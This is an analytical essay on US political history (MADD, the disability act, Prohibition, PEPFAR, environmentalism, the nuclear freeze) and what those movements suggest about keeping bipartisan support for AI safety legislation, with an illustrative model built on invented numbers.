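Candy Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) in California in 1980, after a driver with several previous convictions killed her 13-year-old daughter. By 1985 MADD had more than 300 chapters and 600,000 volunteers, according to Lerner's *How Americans Learned to Condemn Drunk Driving*. Its leaders were mostly bereaved parents. Lerner traces their methods to the civil rights movement and feminism, but their demands for tougher punishment and for victims' rights suited conservatives in the Reagan years.

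MADD's main national demand was a drinking age of 21. The 1984 law left the decision to the states but withheld 5 per cent, and later 10 per cent, of federal highway money from those that let younger people buy alcohol. The alcohol industry fought the higher drinking age. In the Senate, some conservative Republicans called the penalties blackmail, and Patrick Leahy, a Democrat, asked why the age should be 21 and not 25 or 40. Supporters of the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws tried to put similar pressure on states with broadband grants.

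The National Youth Rights Association's *The National Minimum Drinking Age Act*, which is hostile to the law, breaks down the Senate votes by party. An alternative that would have rewarded states for complying, with no penalties, won 25 of 55 Republicans but only 10 of 42 Democrats, so the parties disagreed somewhat about the policy tool. But large majorities of both voted for the penalties, which passed 81 to 16. President Reagan had threatened a veto to protect states' rights, then changed his mind two weeks before the vote. When he signed the law, he thanked MADD and defended "this judicious use of Federal power" (Reagan Library, 1984).

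Bipartisan agreement on drunk driving lasted into the 1990s. In 1998 the Senate voted 62 to 32 for a national drunk-driving standard proposed by Mike DeWine, a Republican, and Frank Lautenberg, a Democrat. The agreement weakened after 2021, when Congress told the Transportation Department to require technology in new cars that detects impaired drivers and stops them from driving. Opponents call this a "kill switch" and fear government surveillance. MADD (2026) replies that the law authorizes neither tracking nor remote shutdown.

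In November 2023, House Republicans voted 199 to 19 to cut off funding for the requirement, according to The Federalist's *House Republicans Help Dems Preserve Kill Switch Mandate* (2023). Only two Democrats voted to cut it off. A similar attempt failed in January 2026, when 57 Republicans voted to keep the funding (Ratchet+Wrench's *Effort to Stop Kill Switch Technology in Vehicles Fails in U.S. House*). The table gives the share of voting members who took the side that MADD or the other movement favoured.

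| Vote | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition amendment, House, 1917 | 69% | 69% |
| Drinking age of 21, Senate, 1984 | 86% | 82% |
| Americans with Disabilities Act, House, 1990 | 98% | 86% |
| Keep funding for drunk-driving technology, House, 2023 | 99% | 9% |
| Keep funding for drunk-driving technology, House, 2026 | 98% | 26% |

In June 2026 a House committee voted to block the funding. The amendment's sponsors included Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, a Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, the Utah Republican whom the AI safety network Public First supported. Some on the left also resist drunk-driving laws. Progressive groups in California have opposed requiring breathalysers in the cars of all convicted drunk drivers, partly because of the cost to poor offenders, according to CalMatters' *Lawmakers gut major DUI reform through ‘hostile amendments’* (2026).

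### The Americans with Disabilities Act

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 banned discrimination in employment and required access to public places. It covered an estimated 43 million people, though far fewer took part in the campaign. Activists lobbied Congress in person, and in March 1990 about 60 of them left their wheelchairs and crawled up the Capitol steps.

Corada's *Epilogue*, part of a history written for the National Council on Disability, attributes much of the act's success to arguments from both left and right. People on the left could see it as an extension of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Many conservatives hoped it would let disabled people work instead of living on public benefits.

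The Senate passed the Americans with Disabilities Act by 76 votes to 8 in September 1989. Corada's *Fashioning a Durable ADA* reports that by then nearly half the House had cosponsored the bill and no significant opposition had organized. The final House vote was 377 to 28, with 23 Republicans and five Democrats opposed. The Los Angeles Times' *House OKs Disabled Rights Bill; Senate May Act Today* (1990) reported that a few conservatives called the bill a "nightmare". Employers faced costs, but the bill exempted those with fewer than 15 workers and excused changes that would cause undue hardship.

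Disabled voters had also given Republicans an electoral reason to support disability rights. George H. W. Bush spoke strongly for those rights in 1988, and a poll taken just before the election suggested that disabled people's support was a deciding factor in his victory (Corada's *Creating a Workable ADA*). But the Social Welfare History Project's *George Bush and the Americans with Disabilities Act* finds that neither Bush nor his party gained the political benefit he expected from signing the act.

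Congress strengthened the act in 2008 with little opposition, and a Republican president, George W. Bush, signed the changes. Four years later, 38 Republican senators blocked a United Nations disability treaty modelled partly on the American law. Many of them objected that it threatened American sovereignty. The parties might similarly agree on domestic AI audits but not on an international treaty on superintelligence.

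### The Anti-Saloon League

The Anti-Saloon League began in Ohio in 1893 and became a national organization two years later. Ohio State University's *Anti-Saloon League* describes it as a nonpartisan group that worked through churches for a single aim, prohibition. The League backed candidates of either party who would vote against alcohol, whatever else they believed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 4 in every 100 voters in a district follow the League's endorsements, and that half of them normally vote Democratic and half Republican. Without an endorsement, the Democrat leads 51 to 49. If the League endorses the Republican, two Democrats switch and he wins 51 to 49. If it endorses the Democrat, she wins 53 to 47, so both candidates have reason to court the League. If all four followers would vote Democratic regardless, neither candidate would gain by courting them.

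The League launched its campaign for a constitutional amendment in 1913. Brewers, distillers and many German and Irish Americans opposed it, but prohibition had supporters and opponents in both parties. In December 1917 the House approved the Eighteenth Amendment by 282 to 128, and the states ratified it in January 1919. *Constitutional Choices* (2018) argues that the parties' need to manage these internal divisions led to the amendment, which neither national party supported. A movement can therefore win a major law without a bipartisan consensus among elites.

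The League did worse where it took sides. In Maryland, it attacked the Democratic Party, failed to ally with local party bosses, and lost its campaign, according to Citizendium's *Anti-Saloon League*. In 1928, it openly chose between presidential candidates for the first time, endorsing the Republican Herbert Hoover over Al Smith, a Democrat who opposed Prohibition. Its superintendent told the press that Prohibition had never before been an issue in a presidential campaign, according to Time.

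Four years later the Democrats won on a platform that called for repeal, and Prohibition ended in 1933. Taking a side may have hurt the League, but crime, widespread drinking and the Depression had also turned many Republicans against Prohibition. Its long support from both parties did not make it a good policy.

### Debt relief and AIDS treatment abroad

In the late 1990s, churches and charities asked rich countries to cancel poor countries' debts by 2000. Their campaign, Jubilee 2000, took its name from the biblical year in which creditors forgave debts. It collected about 24 million signatures worldwide. The Irish singer Bono lobbied conservative Republicans as well as Democrats. Congress approved $435 million for debt relief in 2000, with help from religious conservatives such as the Alabama Republican Spencer Bachus.

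Many of the same campaigners then turned to AIDS. In 2003 George W. Bush created the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR), which pays for treatment and prevention abroad. KFF's *PEPFAR Reauthorization 2023* puts its first five-year authorization at $15 billion and its second at $48 billion, sums that also covered tuberculosis and malaria. Congress renewed it in 2013 and 2018, when the parties were already far apart on most subjects. PAI's *Just the Math* reports that these renewals passed by voice vote or unanimous consent.

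The agreement on PEPFAR broke down over abortion. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, and the following May the conservative Heritage Foundation accused the Biden administration of using PEPFAR to benefit abortion providers. Roll Call's *PEPFAR reauthorization debate highlights splits in GOP* (2023) reports that Democrats and nonpartisan experts disputed the claim. Anti-abortion groups planned to lower the ratings of members of Congress who voted to renew the programme without new limits. The Spokesman-Review reported that this made a simple renewal politically toxic for most Republicans.

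The House passed a bill with abortion restrictions in September 2023 with no Democratic votes, according to The Washington Times (2023). PEPFAR's authorization lapsed two days later, although funding continued, and in 2024 Congress renewed it for only a year. Few politicians had turned against treating AIDS. In July 2025 Senate Republicans removed a $400 million PEPFAR cut from a package of spending cuts that President Trump had requested.

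AI safety campaigners worry that their own members will bring in other causes. PEPFAR's supporters had mostly avoided the abortion dispute, but outside groups drew them into it by linking the program to abortion.

### The environment and the nuclear freeze

About 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day in April 1970. Environmental groups multiplied, and older ones such as the Sierra Club gained members. The Senate passed the Clean Air Act that year 73 to 0, and President Richard Nixon, a Republican, signed it. Lueck, Ramos Pastrana and Torrens (2022) describe the decade's federal environmental laws as bipartisan.

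But the parties have differed on the environment since at least 1970, when the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, began scoring members of Congress on their votes. Democrats have averaged higher scores throughout, and the gap grew faster after 1990 (LSE, 2024). By 2017, Democratic senators averaged 93 per cent and Republican senators 1 per cent (Eos, *Environmental Ratings Lowest Ever for Congressional Republicans*). The group chooses which votes to count, so the scores may exaggerate the split.

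Energy, mining and manufacturing companies and western landowners bore much of the cost of the new laws. In 1980, Ronald Reagan promised them relief from regulation, which gave Republicans a reason to oppose further rules. Environmental groups increasingly found their allies among Democrats.

The nuclear freeze campaign divided the parties much faster. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, under an agreement that each could verify. Up to a million people rallied for disarmament in New York in June 1982. That month a House committee backed the freeze by 26 votes to 9, with seven Republicans in favour, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *House panel, bucking Reagan, backs A-freeze*. In November, voters in eight of nine states approved freeze measures.

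Reagan wanted nuclear weapons reduced too, but he argued that a freeze would lock in a Soviet advantage. His supporters thought Moscow would agree to cuts only if it faced an American build-up. In May 1983 the House passed a non-binding freeze resolution by 278 to 149. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* describes the opponents as mainly Republican. Illinois Issues (1983) reports that all but one of the Illinois members voted along party lines and that the resolution's main purpose had been to repudiate Reagan's arms policy. That October the Senate voted 58 to 40 to set a freeze proposal aside.

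The campaign lost this vote but may have helped its cause. In 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that went further than a freeze by requiring both countries to destroy a whole class of missiles. The Senate approved it by 93 to 5. Historians disagree about how much the protests contributed to the treaty.

### Which conditions fit the six cases

The cases suggest five conditions that might keep a movement's support in both parties. The entries in this table are judgements, and a historian could dispute several of them.

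| Condition | Drunk driving | Disability | Prohibition | AIDS abroad | Environment | Freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable victims | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| A goal few openly oppose | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Opponents without a lasting home in one party | At first | Mostly | Until the 1920s | Until 2022 | No | No |
| Members in both parties' districts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
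| Willingness to reward either party | Partly | Yes | Until 1928 | Yes | Less over time | Partly |

Identifiable victims probably help a movement keep support in both parties. Lightner could tell a senator about her daughter, whereas freeze campaigners could only describe a war that hadn't happened. But victims aren't enough. Pollution had real victims too, including people choking on smog in Los Angeles, and the parties still divided over it. PEPFAR was also drawn into the abortion dispute, despite the patients it treated.

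The popularity of a movement's goal explains support in both parties less well. Hardly anyone openly opposes clean air, yet the environment became one of the most partisan subjects in Congress. Prohibition had millions of open opponents, yet the same share of each party in the House voted for it. People's views of the remedy seem to matter more than whether they share the goal.

The explanation that best fits these cases is where each movement's opponents stood in party politics. Companies that disliked environmental rules had lasting support in the Republican Party, and the nuclear freeze's chief opponent led that party. Opponents of Prohibition were spread across both parties until the 1920s, when Al Smith, a Democrat, became their champion. PEPFAR's troubles likewise came when a movement already established in one party began to attack the programme.

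The disability act is a partial counterexample. Employers had long been closer to Republicans, but 86 per cent of the House Republicans who voted supported the act. Exemptions for small employers may have given business less reason to prioritize defeating it. The reasoning could also be circular, since opponents may settle in one party because an issue has already polarized. Advocates would need to look at where opponents' money goes and who their allies are before the parties begin to vote differently.

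All six movements had members or sympathizers in both parties' districts, so having them there can't explain why only some of the movements divided the parties. It may still be necessary for keeping support in both parties, because a movement with no members in Republican districts would have little to offer a Republican legislator, but we can't test this with these six movements.

The League's willingness to reward either party helped it, and its failure in Maryland fits the idea that attacking one party hurts a movement. But a movement doesn't have to endorse candidates to keep support in both parties. MADD kept it even though, as a charity, it couldn't make endorsements. It could still praise candidates publicly, as it did Reagan. Rewarding both parties also gets harder once they take opposing positions on the issue. By 1984 the Democratic presidential candidate, Walter Mondale, supported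 a nuclear freeze and Reagan opposed it, so a voter who cared mainly about the freeze had no reason to stay neutral.

The sitting president's position may matter as much as any of these. Nixon, Reagan and both Bushes signed or proposed the measures that won Republican votes on the environment, drinking, disability and AIDS, while Reagan opposed the freeze. Prohibition is the exception. In 1919 Woodrow Wilson, a Democrat, vetoed the law to enforce it, but prohibition had many supporters in both parties in Congress, which overrode him within two days.

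### How AI safety compares

AI companies aren't yet aligned with one party. Leading the Future funds candidates in both, and Anthropic supports some regulation. However, the Trump administration has sided with the industry on state laws. If companies come to depend on Republicans to block safety rules, AI safety would start to resemble environmentalism. The disability act suggests that lawmakers can lower that risk by limiting costs for companies that could be persuaded not to fight. Exempting small developers would do this for start-ups, but safety rules have to cover the companies building the most dangerous systems.

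AI safety has supporters in both parties' districts but few organized members. The local groups that have attracted both Republicans and Democrats mostly oppose data centres, and marches about advanced AI have drawn only hundreds of people. MADD built its own chapters, which took several years and a lot of unpaid work. The League organized faster by working through churches, which already had congregations in both parties' districts. The unions and faith groups that backed the March 2026 declaration on AI could help AI safety in a similar way if their members care enough to act.

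AI safety groups could reward politicians of either party, but their likely followers lean Democratic. In CNN's 2026 exit poll, about two thirds of the voters who called AI and data centres crucial backed Democratic House candidates. To reward a Republican such as Josh Hawley in a general election, a movement drawn from these voters would have to persuade many Democrats to vote for him, and few modern voters change parties over one issue. If the movement first recruited Republicans, they could have more influence in primaries, where they can support a candidate who wants safety tests without voting for a Democrat.

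Severe harm from advanced AI also has few identifiable victims so far. The closest equivalent in AI politics to MADD's founders are the parents who blame chatbots for their children's suicides, some of whom testified to a Senate subcommittee led by Hawley in September 2025. But while the drinking age was meant to prevent the kind of death MADD's members were grieving, a law on children's chatbots wouldn't make a company test whether it can control its most advanced model. People harmed by an AI-assisted attack on a hospital or power grid would have a more direct connection to safety testing.

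Trump's opposition makes the movement's choice of demand important. Reagan dropped his states' rights objection to a national drinking age when the popular measure came up in an election year, but he didn't give up his arms policy for the nuclear freeze campaign. Compulsory outside audits are more like the drinking age measure, since Trump has already signed an accord in which companies promise to use auditors. A national pause is more like the freeze, because its supporters would have to answer the same objection that a rival might gain from it.

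### Remembered successes and less divided parties

Historians write more about movements that won than about those that stayed small or disappeared, so successful ones are easier to find. Some failed campaigns may have met every condition in the table. A better study would start with all movements above a certain size, record each one's early members and opponents, and only then check how the parties voted.

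With only six cases, a condition could also match every outcome by coincidence. Suppose that each condition was unrelated to the outcome and had a 50 per cent chance of being present in any movement. A given condition would then match all six outcomes once in 64 tries, and at least one of five conditions would do so about 8 per cent of the time. Entries such as "partly" and "at first" make it even easier to find a pattern that isn't there.

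The parties were also much less divided in 1984 and 1990. Congress still had many conservative southern Democrats and liberal northeastern Republicans, so almost any law could attract votes from both sides. The partisan gap on MADD's measures grew from 4 points on the drinking age in 1984 to 90 points on drunk-driving technology in 2023, which suggests that party division matters. It can't explain the whole change, because a device that monitors every driver raises privacy objections that a drinking age doesn't. The gap fell to 72 points in 2026, when more Republicans voted to keep the funding.

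PEPFAR is the best recent evidence that a cause can keep support in both parties. Congress renewed it without recorded opposition in 2018, when Democrats and Republicans disagreed sharply about most other issues. But AI safety rules would lack two of its advantages. By 2018 PEPFAR was an established programme with a Republican founder, and it spent public money without imposing duties on an American industry.

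## Whether one-party ownership would be worse than elite bipartisan consensus

AI safety may not keep bipartisan support the way PEPFAR did for almost twenty years. Advocates therefore need to know how much they would lose if one party took up the cause and the other opposed it. One party that works hard for safety rules could achieve more than two that mildly approve of them.

Under one-party ownership, one party campaigns on AI safety, its activists expect results, and it sometimes holds enough power to deliver them. The other party resists most of what it proposes. Under elite bipartisan consensus, leaders of both parties agree on rules after talking to experts and companies, and few voters push them either way. Both parties may fail to act because other issues seem more urgent. It would be unfair to compare a consensus that has produced a good law with a party still out of power, or a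 party in power with a consensus that has produced only speeches.

### What parties do with the issues they own

Issue ownership began as a theory about campaigns. Petrocik argued in *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case Study* (1996) that candidates emphasize problems their party has a reputation for handling well. In presidential elections from 1960 to 1992, he found that candidates did emphasize different problems and that election results varied with the problems voters cared about. If one party owned AI safety, it would have a reason to keep the issue in the news, and its rival would have a reason to change the subject.

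Egan argues that a party comes to own an issue by prioritizing it, not by getting better results or offering more popular policies. The advantage for AI safety would be that a party that owned the issue would probably return to it whenever it governed.

The disadvantage of party ownership is that activists tend to be most rigid on the issues their party owns, so its politicians respond less to changes in public opinion on those issues. Egan's main example is taxes. In April 2012, 72 per cent of Americans wanted people earning at least $1 million a year to pay at least 30 per cent of their income in tax. House Republicans, all but six of whom had signed a pledge against tax increases, passed a budget that cut the top income tax rate from 35 to 25 per cent. Democrats have had similar trouble on health care. In the mid-1970s, unions helped defeat a national health insurance plan because it didn't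 go far enough towards covering everyone.

Activists in a party that owned AI safety might reject compulsory audits because they wanted a pause instead. Someone who thinks voters underestimate the danger could still prefer such a party, because it might keep its position after the public lost interest.

One party's ownership of an issue doesn't stop the other from acting on it. George W. Bush added prescription drugs to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, in 2003, and Democrats continued to own health care as an issue. Green and Jennings also point out that governments have to deal with problems that worry the public, whichever party owns the issue.

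Voters can also associate a party with an issue without thinking it would handle the issue well. Walgrave, Lefevere and Tresh, in *The limits of issue ownership dynamics*, distinguish the party voters think most competent on an issue from the party that comes to mind when they think about it. Democrats could become the party voters associate with AI while half of their own voters still trust neither party on it. Republicans would then have a reason to oppose AI safety, but Democrats would gain few votes by pursuing it.

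### How often one party gets its way

A party that owned AI safety would still have to pass laws, which American parties rarely do alone. The political scientists James Curry and Frances Lee listed 254 priorities that majority parties in Congress set between 1985 and 2016. The parties got nothing on 49 per cent of them and most of what they wanted on 20 per cent. The University of Maryland reports that only ten priorities, or 4 per cent, were clear successes without support from the other party's members and top leaders. Nine of those ten came when one party held the presidency and both chambers.

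Parties have become more united since the 1980s, but no better at passing laws without the other party's votes. The Miller Center's *The Continuing Necessity for Bipartisanship* reports that in the decade to 2022, most of the minority party voted for 64 per cent of important new laws, and at least a tenth of the minority party voted for 90 per cent of them.

These figures cover only bills that passed, and most bills of every kind fail, so they don't show that a bipartisan AI bill would be likely to pass. The ten party victories include some major laws, such as the Affordable Care Act and the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis. A party that owns AI safety should therefore expect few chances to legislate, but it could pass a major law when it gets one.

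Presidents who can't get a bill through Congress often turn to executive action. The Miller Center describes how courts restricted or overturned Obama's climate plan, Trump's use of Pentagon money for a border wall and Biden's student loan relief. One-party ownership of AI safety could lead to executive orders that courts strike down or the next president revokes, as Trump revoked Biden's order on AI.

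### What happens to laws when power changes hands

In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell tracked the budgets of federal domestic programmes created since 1971. Programmes were more likely to shrink or end once the party balance in Congress had shifted from what it was when they were created. This suggests that laws passed by one party are at more risk, but the fates of individual laws have varied widely.

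| Law | Votes to pass it | What Congress did later |
|---|---|---|
| Affordable Care Act, 2010 | Senate 60–39, House 219–212 | Rejected repeal in 2017, but removed or cut some parts |
| Dodd-Frank Act, 2010 | Senate 60–39, House 237–192 | Loosened rules for mid-sized banks in 2018 |
| Climate law (Inflation Reduction Act), 2022 | Senate 51–50, House 220–207 | Ended or shortened many of its tax credits in 2025 |
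| Clean Air Act amendments, 1990 | Senate 89–10, House 401–25 | Kept the main programmes |
| No Child Left Behind Act, 2001 | Senate 87–10, House 381–41 | Replaced it with a looser law in 2015 |

No Republican voted for the final version of the Affordable Care Act. In 2017, when Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress, the House voted 217–213 to repeal much of the law. A narrower repeal then failed in the Senate by 49 votes to 51, because three Republicans joined the Democrats. By then about 20 million people had gained health insurance, and some Republican governors had expanded Medicaid with money from the law. Later that year Congress removed the tax penalty for going without insurance, and in 2025 it added work requirements for many adults covered by the Medicaid expansion.

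The 2022 climate law also passed without a Republican vote, but it had been in force for less than two and a half years when Republicans took control of Congress and the presidency. Much of its money was going to factories in Republican districts, and 18 House Republicans had asked their leaders in 2024 to protect some of its tax credits. Yet only two House Republicans opposed the bill that ended the credits for electric cars and shortened those for wind and solar power. It passed the Senate 51–50 and the House 218–214, and the savings helped pay for tax cuts. Credits for nuclear power and batteries largely survived, as did the law's separate measures on drug prices.

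A law requiring AI safety tests wouldn't give voters insurance or a tax credit, and people rarely know when a safety rule has protected them, so few would defend it. But it would probably be harder to repeal than the climate credits, which Congress both passed and cut through the budget procedure that avoids the filibuster. A testing rule isn't a budget measure, so opponents would normally have to overcome a filibuster to repeal it.

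Dodd-Frank may therefore be the closest of these cases to AI safety. It regulated a powerful industry, and only three Republican senators supported it. Its biggest rollback came in 2018, when Republicans lacked the votes to loosen it alone and 17 members of the Senate's Democratic side joined them to exempt mid-sized banks from some of its strictest rules.

No Child Left Behind also passed with bipartisan support but didn't last. Leaders of both parties agreed to test pupils every year and penalize schools that fell behind. As more schools missed the targets, conservatives objected to federal control and teachers' unions to the testing, and Congress returned most decisions about failing schools to the states. The Clean Air Act amendments lasted much better, although presidents have repeatedly tightened and loosened regulations under the act.

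Eric Patashnik argues in *Reforms at Risk* (2008) that reforms last when people and companies make investments that depend on them. AI audits could create a group with such investments. Illinois legislator Daniel Didech told colleagues that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already carry out the audits, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Auditors would have a reason to defend a law that gave them work. AI companies that had already paid to comply might have one too, because they wouldn't want rivals to avoid the cost.

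Five laws are too few to show whether party-line or bipartisan laws last longer. But they suggest that a law's survival can depend as much on how many years pass before the opposing party takes power, and what people have gained by then, as on the original vote.

### Party votes on state AI laws

Three states with Democratic governors and legislatures have passed bills on catastrophic risk from the most advanced models. The Republican numbers in the table are minimums. For New York and Illinois, they are the yes votes that remain if every Democrat voted yes. For California, they are counts of the Republicans among the supporters named in FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

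| Bill | Votes | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, 2025 | Senate 29–8, Assembly 59–7 | At least 4 in the Assembly |
| New York RAISE Act, June 2025 | Senate 58–1, Assembly 119–22 | At least 17 in the Senate and 16 in the Assembly |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Senate 52–5, House 110–0 | At least 12 in the Senate and 32 in the House |

California's SB 53 lost support as it grew stronger. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) records a 37–0 Senate vote in May, with all ten Republicans in favour. That version mainly protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. Later amendments required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and eight senators opposed the final bill. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that, before the final vote, legislators also dropped a requirement for outside audits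 starting in 2030.

Illinois then passed a stronger bill with less opposition. SB 315 requires annual independent audits, which Broadband Breakfast's *Illinois Clears Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2026) calls a first for American AI legislation. On 13 May John Curran, the Republican leader in the state Senate, complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being the auditor (WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*). Legislators added qualifications for auditors and protection for trade secrets. Two weeks later Curran became one of the bill's 11 Republican sponsors (LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026)). California's bill had only Democratic sponsors (LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025)).

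The Illinois vote is the best evidence that Republicans will support mandatory rules on severe harm from AI. But Republicans in these states didn't have the votes to stop the bills, so they gave up little by voting yes. Democrats led on all three bills and many Republicans went along, which is almost as consistent with one-party ownership as with consensus. A similar vote in a legislature that Republicans control would be stronger evidence.

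### What the leaders might agree on

Critics of elite consensus expect it to produce weak rules. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) reports that legislators were seeking a "de facto" national standard at the urging of industry lobbyists. Jon Iwry, who researches AI accountability at the University of Pennsylvania, called many of the bill's requirements modest for a technology whose makers can't reliably control it. The attorney general can seek up to $3 million per violation, which is 0.6 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. None of the three states requires a company to get permission before releasing a model.

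Federal consensus has been weaker still. In May 2026 Trump declined to sign an order setting up voluntary safety tests. He ordered a voluntary process the next month, and the companies' promises in the September accord are voluntary too.

Leaders of both parties may also agree to speed up AI development. In 2022 both parties supported subsidies for American semiconductor factories, partly to compete with China. A bipartisan AI bill could combine security tests with quicker permits and more public money for computing power. Its supporters would see this as keeping the most dangerous technology in safer hands, while advocates of a pause would think it adds to the danger.

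Bipartisan agreement can also disappear once rules become burdensome, as it did over school testing. When few voters follow the issue, leaders lose little support by abandoning a safety rule.

Defenders of elite consensus can point to its speed. The Illinois sponsor filed the main amendment on 11 May, and both chambers had approved the bill by 27 May. Congress also moved quickly under divided government in 2020, when it approved more than $3 trillion in pandemic aid. But Illinois was copying laws that other states had spent two years arguing over, and Congress was responding to an obvious emergency.

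Quiet negotiation also allows experts to help shape the rules. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom convened a working group to draft a framework for regulating the most advanced models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). California's definition of "catastrophic risk" covers incidents that injure at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, MultiState (2025) reports. Such a definition is easier to revise when neither party has campaigned on it.

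The case for consensus is strongest on international agreements. The Senate can approve a treaty only by a two-thirds vote, which neither party is likely to have alone. A president can join some agreements without the Senate, but other countries may doubt that a successor will honour them. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement under Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Biden and left again after Trump returned. A government asked to limit its own AI development would have good reason to check whether both American parties supported the deal.

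### What divided government allows in 2027

Democrats will control Congress in 2027, but Trump will keep his veto, so even a party that fully owned AI safety could not pass its own programme before 2029. Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, reports that analysts still expect strong investment in AI in 2027. Their forecast suggests that they don't foresee federal rules that would slow the industry much.

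The Cato Institute sees openings for bipartisan laws on data privacy, government surveillance and autonomous weapons. Of these, only autonomous weapons comes close to AI safety. Democrats can also hold hearings, summon executives and attach reporting requirements to spending or defence bills that Trump wants to sign. They can refuse to pass a new moratorium on state laws, although the Justice Department can still challenge those laws in court.

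More AI policymaking will probably move to the states, where legislators introduced over 1,000 AI bills in the last two sessions. The Cato Institute objects that one state's rules for developers can end up governing the whole country, which is what supporters of the Illinois bill hope will happen.

### A comparison with invented numbers

A rough way to compare the alternatives is to multiply three quantities:

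*expected protection = chance that a law passes × its strength × years in force*

All the numbers below are invented, and they cover federal law from 2027 through 2036. A strength of 100 per cent means the law includes everything advocates of strict rules want, so the results are in years of full protection.

| Alternative | Chance of passing | Strength | Years in force | Expected protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
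| One party champions AI safety | 25% | 80% | 6 | 1.20 |
| Elite bipartisan consensus | 60% | 30% | 8 | 1.44 |
| Neither party acts until an accident | 10% | 30% | 4 | 0.12 |

The consensus law takes effect at the start of 2029 and stays in force. The party's law starts a year later, because the party must first win the presidency, and repeal shortens it by another year on average. Both do far better than inaction. Consensus comes out slightly ahead, but small changes to the assumptions reverse the order.

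| Changed assumption | One party | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| The party's law has a 35% chance of passing | 1.68 | 1.44 |
| The consensus law has a 40% chance of passing | 1.20 | 0.96 |
| The consensus law has a strength of 15% | 1.20 | 0.72 |
| The consensus collapses after 4 years | 1.20 | 0.72 |
| Opponents repeal the party's law after 3 years | 0.60 | 1.44 |
| Rules with a strength below 50% achieve nothing | 1.20 | 0 |
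| Dangerous systems arrive at the start of 2030 | 0 | 0.18 |

Curry and Lee's findings support a low chance for the party's law, but they are little help in judging whether 60 per cent is reasonable for a consensus law. The laws' strength is harder to estimate. If publishing test results makes companies much more careful, a modest law may deserve more than 30 per cent. But it might deserve close to nothing if preventing loss of control requires the power to stop a release and the law doesn't grant that power.

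The multiplication also leaves out backlash. Suppose one-party ownership adds a 20 per cent chance that the opposing party blocks state laws for five years, and those laws provide 20 per cent of full protection. The expected loss is 0.2 years of full protection (0.20 × 0.20 × 5), which lowers the total for one-party ownership from 1.20 to 1.00.

Time matters most to people who expect dangerous systems soon. The last row counts only the years before those systems arrive. By then the consensus law has been in force for one year, while the party's law comes too late. This favours working with Trump and Republicans in Congress now, even if the resulting rules are modest. Someone who expects danger by 2030 and thinks modest rules are useless would get nothing from either law, and would have to look to measures that can take effect sooner, such as executive orders, stricter state laws or restraint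 by the companies.
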